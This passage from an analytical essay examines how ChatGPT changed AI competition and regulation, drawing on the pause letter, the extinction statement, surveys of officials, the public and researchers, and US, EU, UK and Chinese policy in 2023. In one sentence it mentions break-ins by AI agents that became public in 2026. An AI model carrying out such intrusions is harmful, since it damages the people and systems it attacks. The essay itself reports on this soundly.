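The paper contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research. It released Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. CSET's researchers wrote that by waiting until another company had a similarly capable product, Anthropic gave up possible revenue and showed that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to encourage. They classed the lost revenue as an instalment cost and thought Anthropic was trying to promote better habits in the industry.

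Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, sat on OpenAI's board. According to Axios (2023), the paper became one source of tension between the board and Altman, whom the board dismissed in November 2023 and reinstated after a staff revolt. Toner had written it as a CSET researcher, but Altman understandably disliked a director praising a competitor.

The comparison also has a weakness, because the public had barely heard of Claude in 2022 and few people could see what Anthropic was giving up. Outsiders can mistake a company that is quietly holding back for one about to launch, and Anthropic's restraint doesn't seem to have reassured even OpenAI. The *New York Times* reported in February 2023 that OpenAI had planned to release chatbots with GPT-4, but rushed out ChatGPT in about two weeks, partly because some executives feared that rivals would launch theirs first.

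Anthropic also felt the pressure once it entered the market. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had predicted in a pitch to investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

### The pause letter

In late March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause, which governments would impose if the companies didn't agree quickly. Ordinary AI research could continue during the pause, while developers and independent experts wrote shared safety rules for outsiders to audit. The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities and legal liability for harm.

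More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, when Fortune (2023) noted that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had yet to comment. The total eventually passed 31,000. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The Decoder found three DeepMind researchers among the names, along with Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI made image generators. Some early names were fake, so FLI had to tighten its checks.

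*FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answered the objection that other countries would catch up. FLI replied that six months was too short for that, and that nobody would win by building an AI that might be uncontrollable. It also believed that the laboratories would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

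In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, competing teams can't make the kind of agreement FLI was proposing. But FLI conceded that the rules it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". A pause short enough to protect the leaders' position was therefore too short to finish the rules, and a longer one would have raised the question of who might catch up again.

No leading laboratory announced a pause. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He also said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so a six-month pause might have changed little for the company. It would have disrupted Google more, which announced in May that it was training its next model, Gemini.

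### The extinction statement

On 30 May another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a 22-word statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority on the same scale as pandemics and nuclear war. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, said he had avoided listing many possible measures because that would dilute the message. The statement was meant to unite people who disagreed about the details.

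This time more than 350 people signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also signed, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in risk of extinction* (2023). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Bengio, professors from Chinese universities and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely about AI's dangers. Meta's leaders and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, didn't sign.

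Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) pointed out that the new statement had no more technical nuance than the letter Altman had criticised, but it had dropped the call for a pause. Company leaders could therefore sign it and keep training models.

### Why warn about your own product?

One explanation is that they were sincerely worried but felt unable to stop alone. In early 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In its charter, OpenAI promises that if a careful rival comes close to building human-level AI first, it will stop competing with that rival and help it. Hendrycks told Roose that many people in the field had expressed such fears privately. Many signatories, including most of the academics, had no AI company to promote.

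The other explanation is self-interest. On the day the statement appeared, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility that it was a marketing ploy. A product that might endanger humanity sounds powerful, which can attract investors. Talk of extinction can also draw attention away from present harms such as false answers and biased decisions. Altman supported government licences for the most capable models, and licences can burden small competitors more than large ones. In June, *TIME* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union in 2022 not to class its general-purpose models as "high risk" under a planned AI law, a label that would have brought strict legal requirements.

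Musk's signature on the pause letter raises the same suspicion. He had registered a new AI company, X.AI, about two weeks before the letter appeared, and a pause at GPT-4's level would have given him time to catch up. But he had also warned about AI for years, so we can't tell from his signature which motive mattered more.

Under CSET's idea of costly signals, a warning is more credible when the person who gives it sacrifices something. Company leaders who signed the extinction statement drew some criticism but committed themselves to nothing, so both explanations predict that they would sign. Hinton gave up a job, which is better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's delay in 2022 is also fairly good evidence, although a young company might have had commercial reasons to wait. OpenAI's months of testing are some evidence of sincerity, but its decision not to wait the further six months its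 forecasters had considered is some evidence against it. Toner later applied a similar standard to OpenAI's training pause of August 2026. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she called the pause a positive sign and argued that laboratories needed to give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards.

The two motives can also work together. A chief executive who thinks AI is dangerous, and that someone will build it anyway, can easily conclude that his own company should be the one to build it. He may sincerely believe this, but ambition would lead him to do the same thing.

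### Did ChatGPT start the race?

Before ChatGPT appeared, the companies had already built much of what they released in early 2023. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022. Microsoft's search team said that OpenAI had shared its next model with them that summer, and Microsoft had been testing an earlier chatbot in Bing since late 2020. Google already had LaMDA, and Anthropic had Claude. If the *New York Times* account is right, ChatGPT was partly a response to fear of rivals. So ChatGPT can't have started the competition to build these systems.

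ChatGPT seems to have changed Google's plans. Pichai reorganised work around AI in response to a "code red", the company set up a "green lane" to speed up its reviews, and Bard reached the public less than four months after ChatGPT. Google might have released a chatbot in 2023 anyway, but the code red and the green lane are hard to explain as plans it already had. The evidence for both comes from press reports about internal decisions, and nobody has measured how much less testing Google's products received.

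Without ChatGPT, the alarm would probably have come a few months later. Microsoft was already working with OpenAI's new model, and OpenAI planned to release GPT-4 with chatbots in early 2023. Google would have had a little more time to test its own system. But the public would have encountered a much more capable model first, and the shock might have been greater.

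## How far opinion moved after ChatGPT

Google's managers treated ChatGPT as an emergency, but we can't infer from this that politicians, voters or researchers also changed their minds. The best evidence comes from three sets of surveys that asked similar people the same questions before and after November 2022. They cover local politicians in the United States, American adults, and AI researchers.

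### Local politicians

In spring 2022 the polling organisation CivicPulse asked 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and townships about AI. In May and June 2023 it put the same questions to 504 officials. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, compared the answers:

| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI (all officials) | 56% | 74% |
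| The government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| The government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
| AI's effect on the US until 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's effect on the US until 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

These figures for all officials moved by 15 to 20 percentage points. With about 500 people in each wave, chance alone would rarely move them by more than six. The gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16. Republicans seem to have moved further than Democrats, but Hatz and colleagues couldn't rule out that this difference was due to chance.

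The officials became more supportive of regulation in general, but Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in support for any of the fifteen policies they asked about, which included stricter privacy law, checks for bias in hiring software and rules to keep AI systems safe and fair. In Kingdon's terms, more officials had recognised a problem, but no single solution had clearly gained support. The survey may have missed some real changes, because each official saw only five of the policies, so only about a third of them answered each question.

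The officials became much gloomier about the period up to 2100, but the main analysis, which counted "I don't know" as a neutral answer, found no significant change in the effects they expected between 2025 and 2050. When Hatz and colleagues instead estimated what those who gave that answer would otherwise have said, the 2023 results became significantly more pessimistic about jobs, quality of life, the economy, democracy and misinformation. The officials probably grew more worried about the next few decades, but that finding depends on how "I don't know" answers are counted.

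Few of these worries amount to fear of disaster. Across both waves, 83% of officials expected AI to increase surveillance and 69% expected more misinformation. The most popular policy was stricter data privacy, with 80% support. Someone with those concerns can want regulation without thinking about extinction. The question about effects up to 2100 comes closer to measuring fear of disaster, but an official who expected mass unemployment could also have answered negatively.

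Local politicians have no say over chip exports or defence, but they can influence state law. Hatz and colleagues give the example of Seattle, whose AI guidelines helped shape legislation in Washington state. Still, 57% of the officials thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and about half felt too poorly informed to make them. Their answers may be better evidence of the political mood than of what laws they were ready to write.

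Hatz and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect further large jumps in support for regulation as AI advanced. They have no third survey wave to test this, but a longer series of polls on a related question gives a rough check.

### The American public

Pew Research Center regularly asks American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* gives these results:

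| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2021 poll is the safest baseline because it came at least eleven months before ChatGPT. The share of people who were mainly concerned rose by 15 points over the next two years, almost all of it between the 2022 and 2023 polls. Between those two polls, the group with mixed feelings shrank by 10 points and the mainly excited group by 5, so most of the change seems to have come from people who were already partly worried.

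The figure hardly moved after 2023. In its latest poll, from 22 to 28 June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults, with a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the small changes since 2023 could all be due to chance. AI systems improved enormously over those three years. If every advance raised public worry by a similar amount, the figure should have kept rising.

One possible reason is that most people didn't notice many of the later advances, such as o3. Another is that Pew's question doesn't measure how worried people are, so someone who was mildly worried in 2023 and terrified in 2026 would have given the same answer both times. Worry can also grow in one group while the total stays the same. Pew Research Center found in 2026 that concern among young adults had continued to climb and that more Americans were worried about losing jobs to AI.

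Another possible explanation is that ChatGPT was unusual. People can discover only once that a computer can hold a conversation, and later models may have seemed like better versions of something familiar. If so, it would take a new kind of event to move opinion again. We can't tell from the June 2026 poll whether the break-ins by AI agents were such an event, because they became public the following month.

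### When researchers expect human-level AI

If a visible advance raises both fears, it should do so by changing what people expect AI to become. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed these expectations among researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes how the group turns the answers into a forecast. Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. The forecast is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

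In 2016 the forecast year was 2061. By the 2022 survey, before ChatGPT, it had moved only to 2060. The next survey, which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) dates to October 2023, put it at 2047, a shift of thirteen years in little more than one year.

A fourth survey followed in December 2024, though AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the date had moved forward again, to 2042. The surveys also asked when machines would be able to do every job, and how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power:

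| Survey | Even chance that AI can do every task | Even chance that AI can do every job | Chance of extinction or similar, median | Chance of extinction or similar, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% | 18.3% |

The dates themselves deserve little trust. A job is made up of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close together, yet they are more than fifty years apart in every row. Grace and colleagues couldn't explain the gap. The answers also depend heavily on how the main question is worded. In 2023, researchers asked for the year matching a given probability put the 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked for the probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

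The direction of the change is more reliable. AI Impacts also used both wordings in 2022. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reported a combined forecast of 37 years, and even the later of the two 2023 answers was sooner, at 34 years. The forecast date for automating every job also moved 48 years earlier. The 2023 survey covered researchers from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on the answers.

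Other evidence suggests that forecasts were not moving strongly towards earlier dates before ChatGPT. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from late 2019, in which machine-learning researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. A small group of them had also taken part in an earlier survey, and their combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was so small that the shift could have been due to chance. Researchers' forecasts had stayed at roughly 2060 through several years of technical progress, including the release of GPT-3 in 2020.

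This is good evidence for the first step from a visible advance to fear. Something between mid-2022 and late 2023 persuaded researchers that powerful AI was closer. Their forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, forecasts moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average shift was one year. Most of those tasks were already expected within a few years, so their forecasts had less room to move, but researchers may also have changed their general outlook more than their view of any particular skill.

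Researchers are an odd group to test this on, though, because they don't need a free chatbot to learn what AI can do. GPT-4's technical quality may have impressed them more than ChatGPT's popularity did. The public's views may also have had less room to shift, since many Americans in GovAI's 2018 poll already expected advanced AI within about ten years.

### Closer, but no more dangerous?

The researchers' answers in 2023 do not show the second step, from higher expectations to greater fear. The expected date moved thirteen years earlier, but the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster stayed at 5%. On a question about people failing to control advanced AI, the median was 10% in both years. On another question, about the long-run effects of human-level AI, the average estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

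One reason may be that the extinction questions asked in both years had no deadline. Someone who sees a 5% chance that AI will eventually destroy humanity can keep that estimate after learning that AI will arrive sooner. That person still has more reason to worry, because any disaster would come within the lifetimes of more people alive today and leave less time to prepare. But greater urgency might also have increased support for safety research. In 2023, 70% of researchers wanted society to give that research higher priority, only slightly more than the year before.

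By December 2024 the median had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen by only about two points. The doubling exaggerates the change because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. If slightly under half of a group answer 10% or more, the median can be 5%, and a few changed answers will raise it to 10%. Still, both figures rose, and researchers may have taken longer to revise their views of the danger than to revise their predicted dates.

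All these figures come from the minority of researchers who answered AI Impacts' surveys, about 15% of those contacted in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Portfolio adds that researchers at the companies building the most advanced models are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws its names from.

### Was ChatGPT the cause?

None of these surveys had a control group. To isolate ChatGPT's effect, we would want to compare people who had encountered it with similar people who hadn't, but by mid-2023 probably few American politicians or AI researchers hadn't. So we know that opinion changed after the launch, but not how much it would have changed anyway.

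GPT-4, the rival chatbots and the pause letter also appeared between the survey waves. The extinction statement came out during CivicPulse's 2023 fieldwork or just before it. Hatz and colleagues accept that they can't rule out other influences.

The idea that visible advances raise fear doesn't depend much on whether ChatGPT or GPT-4 had the greater effect, since people outside the field noticed both. It depends more on whether the letters changed people's minds. If they did, the fear came partly from well-known scientists and company leaders telling the public to worry, and a similar advance without such warnings might have had a weaker effect. The effects of the models and the warnings are hard to separate even in principle, because the pause letter was a response to the new models.

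Hatz and colleagues also have only one measurement from before ChatGPT. If support for regulation had been rising by several points a year since 2020, part of that rise would appear in their results as a change after the launch. The AI Impacts series gives better evidence against an earlier trend, because researchers' predicted dates had barely changed for six years. Pew's polls also show little change before the launch, but only over a short period.

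Different people answered the two waves of the local politicians' survey, so we can't tell whether any individual changed their mind, and the types of people who took part may also have differed. Party doesn't explain the result, because Republicans, who support regulation less than Democrats do, rose from 55% of the sample to 59% in 2023, which should have lowered overall support slightly. Hatz and colleagues also adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but no adjustment can fully correct for the possibility that some officials answered a questionnaire about AI in 2023 because the subject had started to alarm them.

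If a survey was already under way when ChatGPT launched, comparing people interviewed just before and just after could help separate ChatGPT's effect from GPT-4's. But the comparison would capture only the first few days, when many people hadn't yet tried the chatbot or heard what others thought of it.

### Little evidence on the fear of falling behind

None of these three series asked people whether they feared a rival getting ahead in AI. Pew's question is about AI in daily life, so a voter who worried mainly about China had no obvious way to say so. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers whether faster or slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% chose faster while 35% chose slower. But it told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which ruled out a rival gaining an advantage.

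Hatz and colleagues came closest with three questions, about great-power war, international conflicts and subsidies for American chip-making. The officials answered on five-point scales from −2 to 2. The following changes between 2022 and 2023 come from the paper's statistical model, with the margin of uncertainty for Democrats in brackets:

| Question | Change among Democrats | Change among Republicans |
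|---|---|---|
| Should the government regulate AI? | +0.37 (0.18 to 0.57) | +0.66 |
| Will AI make a great-power war more likely? | +0.11 (−0.08 to 0.30) | +0.20 |
| Will AI lead to more conflicts and wars? | +0.11 (−0.09 to 0.30) | +0.14 |
| Would subsidies for chips and AI hardware benefit the US? | +0.27 (−0.03 to 0.57) | +0.16 |

Only the change on regulation is statistically significant. The other three estimates are all positive, though, and the one for chip subsidies among Democrats is almost three-quarters as large as the one for regulation. Only about a third of officials saw the subsidy question, so a real increase could easily have gone undetected.

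Even a clear increase would have been hard to interpret. An official may want chip subsidies to create factory jobs or to avoid shortages. Chips were also in the news for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, since Congress had approved large subsidies for chip-making in the summer of 2022 and the export controls followed in October. The questions about war measure the fear of falling behind even less directly. Across both waves, 56% of officials expected AI to make a great-power war more likely, but such a war would be a disaster whoever was ahead, and someone worried about it might want to slow the race down.

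Political speech might offer a better measure, such as the share of congressional hearings or speeches on AI that presented China as a competitor before and after November 2022. A share would be more useful than a count of mentions, because Congress paid more attention to AI as a whole in 2023 and mentions of China would probably have risen as a result. The chip controls would still complicate the comparison. Polls about which country leads in AI are not a good substitute, because GovAI's 2018 poll and Pew's 2026 poll were eight years apart and used different questions. People can also believe that China is ahead without being afraid of it.

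The survey evidence is therefore much stronger for a rise in general worry about AI than for a rise in fear of falling behind. The best evidence that this fear rose comes from what companies did, above all Google's "code red". A change is harder to find among governments, because American officials were already trying to protect their lead before ChatGPT appeared. If their fear of China was high in October 2022, a later survey might have shown little increase.

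## What governments did in 2023: regulation and competition together

Government decisions in 2023 are better evidence of the fear of falling behind than the surveys are. On 17 October the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on selling AI chips to China. On 30 October President Joe Biden told the same department to collect safety-test results from companies building the most powerful models. The European Union, Britain and China also tried to control AI without falling behind in it.

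### Many American bills, few laws

Members of Congress proposed 88 bills mentioning AI in 2022 and 181 in 2023, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* from Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University. Only one passed in 2023. Stanford HAI thinks the increase was probably a response to ChatGPT and growing public awareness. Some of the increase would have come anyway, because 2023 was the first year of a two-year Congress, and members introduce more bills in the first year than in the second.

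The bills addressed both fears. One would have required health officials to assess whether AI could help someone create a biological weapon, and another would have banned deceptive AI-made material about candidates in federal elections. Others would have given American researchers more computing power or made it easier for the Pentagon to buy AI for cyber-defence. A proposed national commission would have drafted rules to reduce AI's risks while preserving American leadership. We can infer from the doubling that Congress was paying more attention to AI, but not which fear was the cause.

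US federal agencies issued 25 regulations mentioning AI in 2023, up from 16 the year before. Among those in which AI played a substantial part, Stanford HAI classed ten as restricting AI and three as expanding it. The restrictions may not all reflect caution, since some may have limited China more than American developers. The most common subject was foreign trade and finance, and the bureau responsible for the chip controls issued four of the 25.

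State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, and 14 became law, as Hatz and colleagues note. Those figures come from *State AI Legislation Surges by 440% in 2023* (2023), by BSA, a trade association for software companies. Stanford HAI counted differently and found 150 bills, up from 61, and 38 new laws. BSA published its count in September, which may partly explain why it found fewer laws, but not why it found more bills. Four state legislatures, including that of Texas, meet only in odd-numbered years, so 2023 was likely to be busier than 2022 anyway.

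The new state laws mostly dealt with everyday harms. Arizona, Minnesota and Texas legislated on AI in law enforcement, six states limited the use of AI to profile people, and three acted against deepfakes (convincing AI-made imitations) in political advertising. Other states set up groups to study AI. These laws fit the worries about surveillance and misinformation that local politicians reported in 2022 and 2023, and have little to do with human extinction or competition with China.

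Other countries' parliaments also talked about AI much more than they legislated. In the 80 countries where Stanford HAI searched parliamentary records, mentions of AI rose from 1,247 to 2,175. The number of AI-related laws passed in a larger group of 128 countries fell from 39 to 28. Laws take time to write, so the drop is weak evidence of how worried politicians were.

### Promises from the companies

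With Congress unlikely to pass a broad AI law soon, the White House asked companies for promises. Biden and Vice-President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in May 2023. On 21 July those four companies, along with Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection, accepted a list of commitments. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they agreed to:

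- test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking
- share information about risks, and about attempts to get around safeguards, with governments and one another
- protect unreleased *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy
- let outsiders find and report security flaws
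- develop ways to mark AI-made content
- publish what their systems can and can't do, and where people shouldn't use them

Most of these promises were about disaster or everyday harm. The promise to protect model weights was also about the fear of falling behind, since a rival that steals the weights gets the model without paying to train it.

Eight more companies joined in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the promises as a bridge to government action. In CSET's terms, the companies had tied their hands with a public promise. But AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Without that oversight, a company could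 break its promise unnoticed and avoid embarrassment.

The promises about testing also applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and others already on the market. OpenAI had already brought in outside testers for GPT-4, so it probably had to change little. The promises were potentially more useful in giving each company some assurance that its competitors would test too. That could reduce the pressure to skip precautions, but only if the companies believed one another.

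### Closing a gap in the chip controls

The export controls of October 2022 caught a chip only if it reached two limits, one for computing performance and one for how fast it could exchange data with other chips. The second limit mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used for this, therefore made a version for China with slower connections:

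| Chip | Performance score (limit 4,800) | Connection speed (limit 600 gigabytes a second) | Needed a licence for China under the 2022 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |

The A800 could do as many calculations as the A100. Nvidia later made the H800, a similar version of its newer H100. By August 2023 China's big internet companies had reportedly ordered about $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips for delivery that year and the next.

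The October 2023 rule dropped the test of connection speed, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences too. It added a limit on performance per unit of chip area, to stop buyers from combining many small chips to get the same power. It also required licences for sales to dozens of other countries from which chips might reach China, and for sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the aim was to keep China from getting chips that could enable AI breakthroughs, especially for military use. In August Biden had ordered limits on American investment in Chinese companies working on chips, quantum technology and some kinds of AI.

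These measures responded to the fear of falling behind and did nothing directly to make American models safer. The rush to build chatbots made the A800 far more valuable to Chinese buyers, though ChatGPT didn't create the gap in the rules and officials might have closed it anyway. Defense Dossier (2024), a journal of the American Foreign Policy Council, describes the controls of 2022, 2023 and 2024 as all aimed at China's hardware for training generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. That description fits the later controls better than those of 2022, which came out before ChatGPT.

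### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations had to tell the government about the training, the measures protecting the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

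A developer would need about 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for three months to reach the order's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, assuming each chip performed 400 trillion calculations a second. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of the threshold, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models. Companies had to report alarming test results, but the order gave officials no new power to stop a model's release.

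The reporting rules were mainly a response to the fear of disaster, but other parts of the same order responded to the fear of falling behind. They made visas easier to get for foreign AI specialists and started a programme to give American researchers computing power and data. The order also called for a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their computers. That could help officials spot someone planning a cyber-attack, or a Chinese company renting chips it couldn't buy.

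Biden could pursue all these aims at once because the reports took companies little time. He would have faced a harder choice if he had wanted the power to delay a launch.

### Europe writes rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act that the European Commission first proposed in April 2021 regulated AI by use. It banned a few practices, such as government systems for scoring citizens' behaviour, and set strict requirements for uses such as hiring and credit checks. But a model like the one behind ChatGPT can write a poem or assess a job application, so it has no single use to regulate.

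National governments had noticed this problem before ChatGPT launched. On 6 December 2022, six days after the launch, they agreed on a negotiating position that they must have begun working on earlier. It extended some of the strict requirements to general-purpose AI and left the details for later. ChatGPT seems to have turned a technical question into a political one. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for much more detailed rules. These would require developers of the underlying models to look for and reduce risks to health, safety and democracy, and chatbot makers to publish summaries of the copyrighted material they had used in training.

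In November, with negotiations nearly finished, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves. In a joint paper, they proposed that developers write codes of conduct and publish descriptions of what their models could do, with no penalties at first. France wanted to protect Mistral, a Paris company founded that April, and Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising Mistral, campaigned against strict rules.

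The three governments argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and that heavy paperwork would hurt young European companies more than Google or OpenAI. The first argument is weak for general-purpose models. A small firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model can't inspect the training data or fix the model's faults, so exempting the developer would have left that firm, which might also be European, with duties it couldn't meet. The second argument is stronger, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over far more customers.

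Negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December, after about three days of talks. Developers of general-purpose models have to provide technical information and respect copyright, but those that let anyone download and modify their models have lighter duties. The strictest duties apply to models that might pose a "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers have to test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

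The threshold was a tenth of the American one, but no European model was known to have passed it when negotiators made the deal. At first, the strictest duties would fall mainly on American companies. This eased the conflict between safety and European competitiveness but did not end it, because a successful European developer would eventually pass the same threshold. Within days, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer invent.

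ChatGPT strengthened the case for rules and also made governments keener to have a national champion. The EU's regulations in 2023 both promoted and restricted AI. Of those in which AI played a substantial part, Stanford HAI classed 12 as expanding AI and eight as restricting it. These don't include the AI Act, which became law in 2024.

### Britain invites China

Britain published plans in March 2023 to leave AI to its existing regulators instead of passing a new law. By the summer, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had set up a task force on the most advanced models and announced an international summit on their dangers. The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

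Former prime minister Liz Truss asked Sunak to withdraw his invitation to China, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and a tool of national security. Other critics worried about spying. Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy had to include trying to work with all the leading AI powers. An AI system that escaped human control in China could also endanger Britain, even though the two governments disagreed about human rights.

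China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology and former AI researcher, to the summit and signed the Bletchley Declaration along with 27 other countries and the EU. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and called for international cooperation. China took no part in a smaller meeting on the second day, where a group of friendly governments and leading companies agreed that governments should help test new models. Sunak had in effect invited China to discuss the shared danger but kept it out of the most practical work.

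The declaration imposed no new requirements. Sheehan (2024) points out in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that Chinese officials had often worried about being left out of international rule-making, so they had reason to sign whether or not they shared the fear of catastrophe. China's signature is therefore weak evidence of concern, as are those of the company leaders who had signed the extinction statement, which also required nothing of them.

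Britain and the United States used the summit to announce the first government AI safety institutes. The British institute planned to test advanced models for dangers, including whether they could help a novice carry out a cyber-attack. The government also hoped the institute would help make Britain the world centre for AI safety research, which gave the country a way to compete despite having few leading AI developers apart from Google DeepMind.

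### ChatGPT as a threat to China

OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, but the chatbot's success still alarmed people there. Zeng (2025) argues in *ChatGPT as a security threat* that it caused anxiety about losing ground to the United States in technology and strategic competition, and about ideological control and the security of the Communist Party's rule. China responded by regulating generative AI to preserve stability at home while developing its own.

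Both anxieties existed in China before ChatGPT, which probably intensified them. *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) describes how the government presented AI as a security matter to mobilise local officials, businesses, academics and the public. Older worries about technological weakness and the regime's survival made this easier. American chip controls had also given Beijing a strong reason to hurry by the time ChatGPT appeared.

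*A Reshaped World?*, an article by scholars at China's Huaqiao University, combines the two. It treats ChatGPT as a reminder of how urgent technological competition had become. It also argues that whoever chooses a chatbot's algorithms and the kind of content it tends to produce gains power over public debate, and that users are less likely to notice this influence than older forms of propaganda. A chatbot is harder to censor than a foreign newspaper article because it can write a new answer for every reader. The article is evidence of what some Chinese academics thought, which may differ from what the leadership believed.

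Fear for the party's control differs somewhat from fear of disaster. A chatbot that gave an honest account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre would threaten nobody's life, yet Chinese censors would consider it dangerous. The two fears are harder to tell apart in Chinese because the word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Calls for safe AI in Chinese documents may refer to a system that people can control, that hackers can't break into, or that won't contradict the party.

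### How China softened its rules

On 11 April 2023 China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI. The final version followed in July and took effect on 15 August. These were the main changes:

| Subject | Draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Covered research and development as well as public services | Exempts models that developers don't offer to the public in China |
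| Training data | Developers must ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Developers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Forbidden output | Developers must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Developers must act promptly, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
| Users' identity | Users must register under their real names | No such requirement |
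| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) where no other law applies | No separate fines |
| Political content | Must reflect "core socialist values" | Must uphold "core socialist values" |

The change on training data probably mattered most to developers. Nobody can guarantee that billions of pages are all true, so every large chatbot would have broken the draft rule. The change on real names mattered less, since China's deepfake rules, in force since January, already required companies to check users' identities.

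Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) note in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the final text gave development and safety equal weight. They connect the softer approach with the leadership's wish to revive the economy after the Covid lockdowns. This motive differs from fear of the United States, although better AI would help with both, and we can't tell from the text which mattered more. Officials relaxed requirements that were technically difficult to meet but kept the political limits on what chatbots could say.

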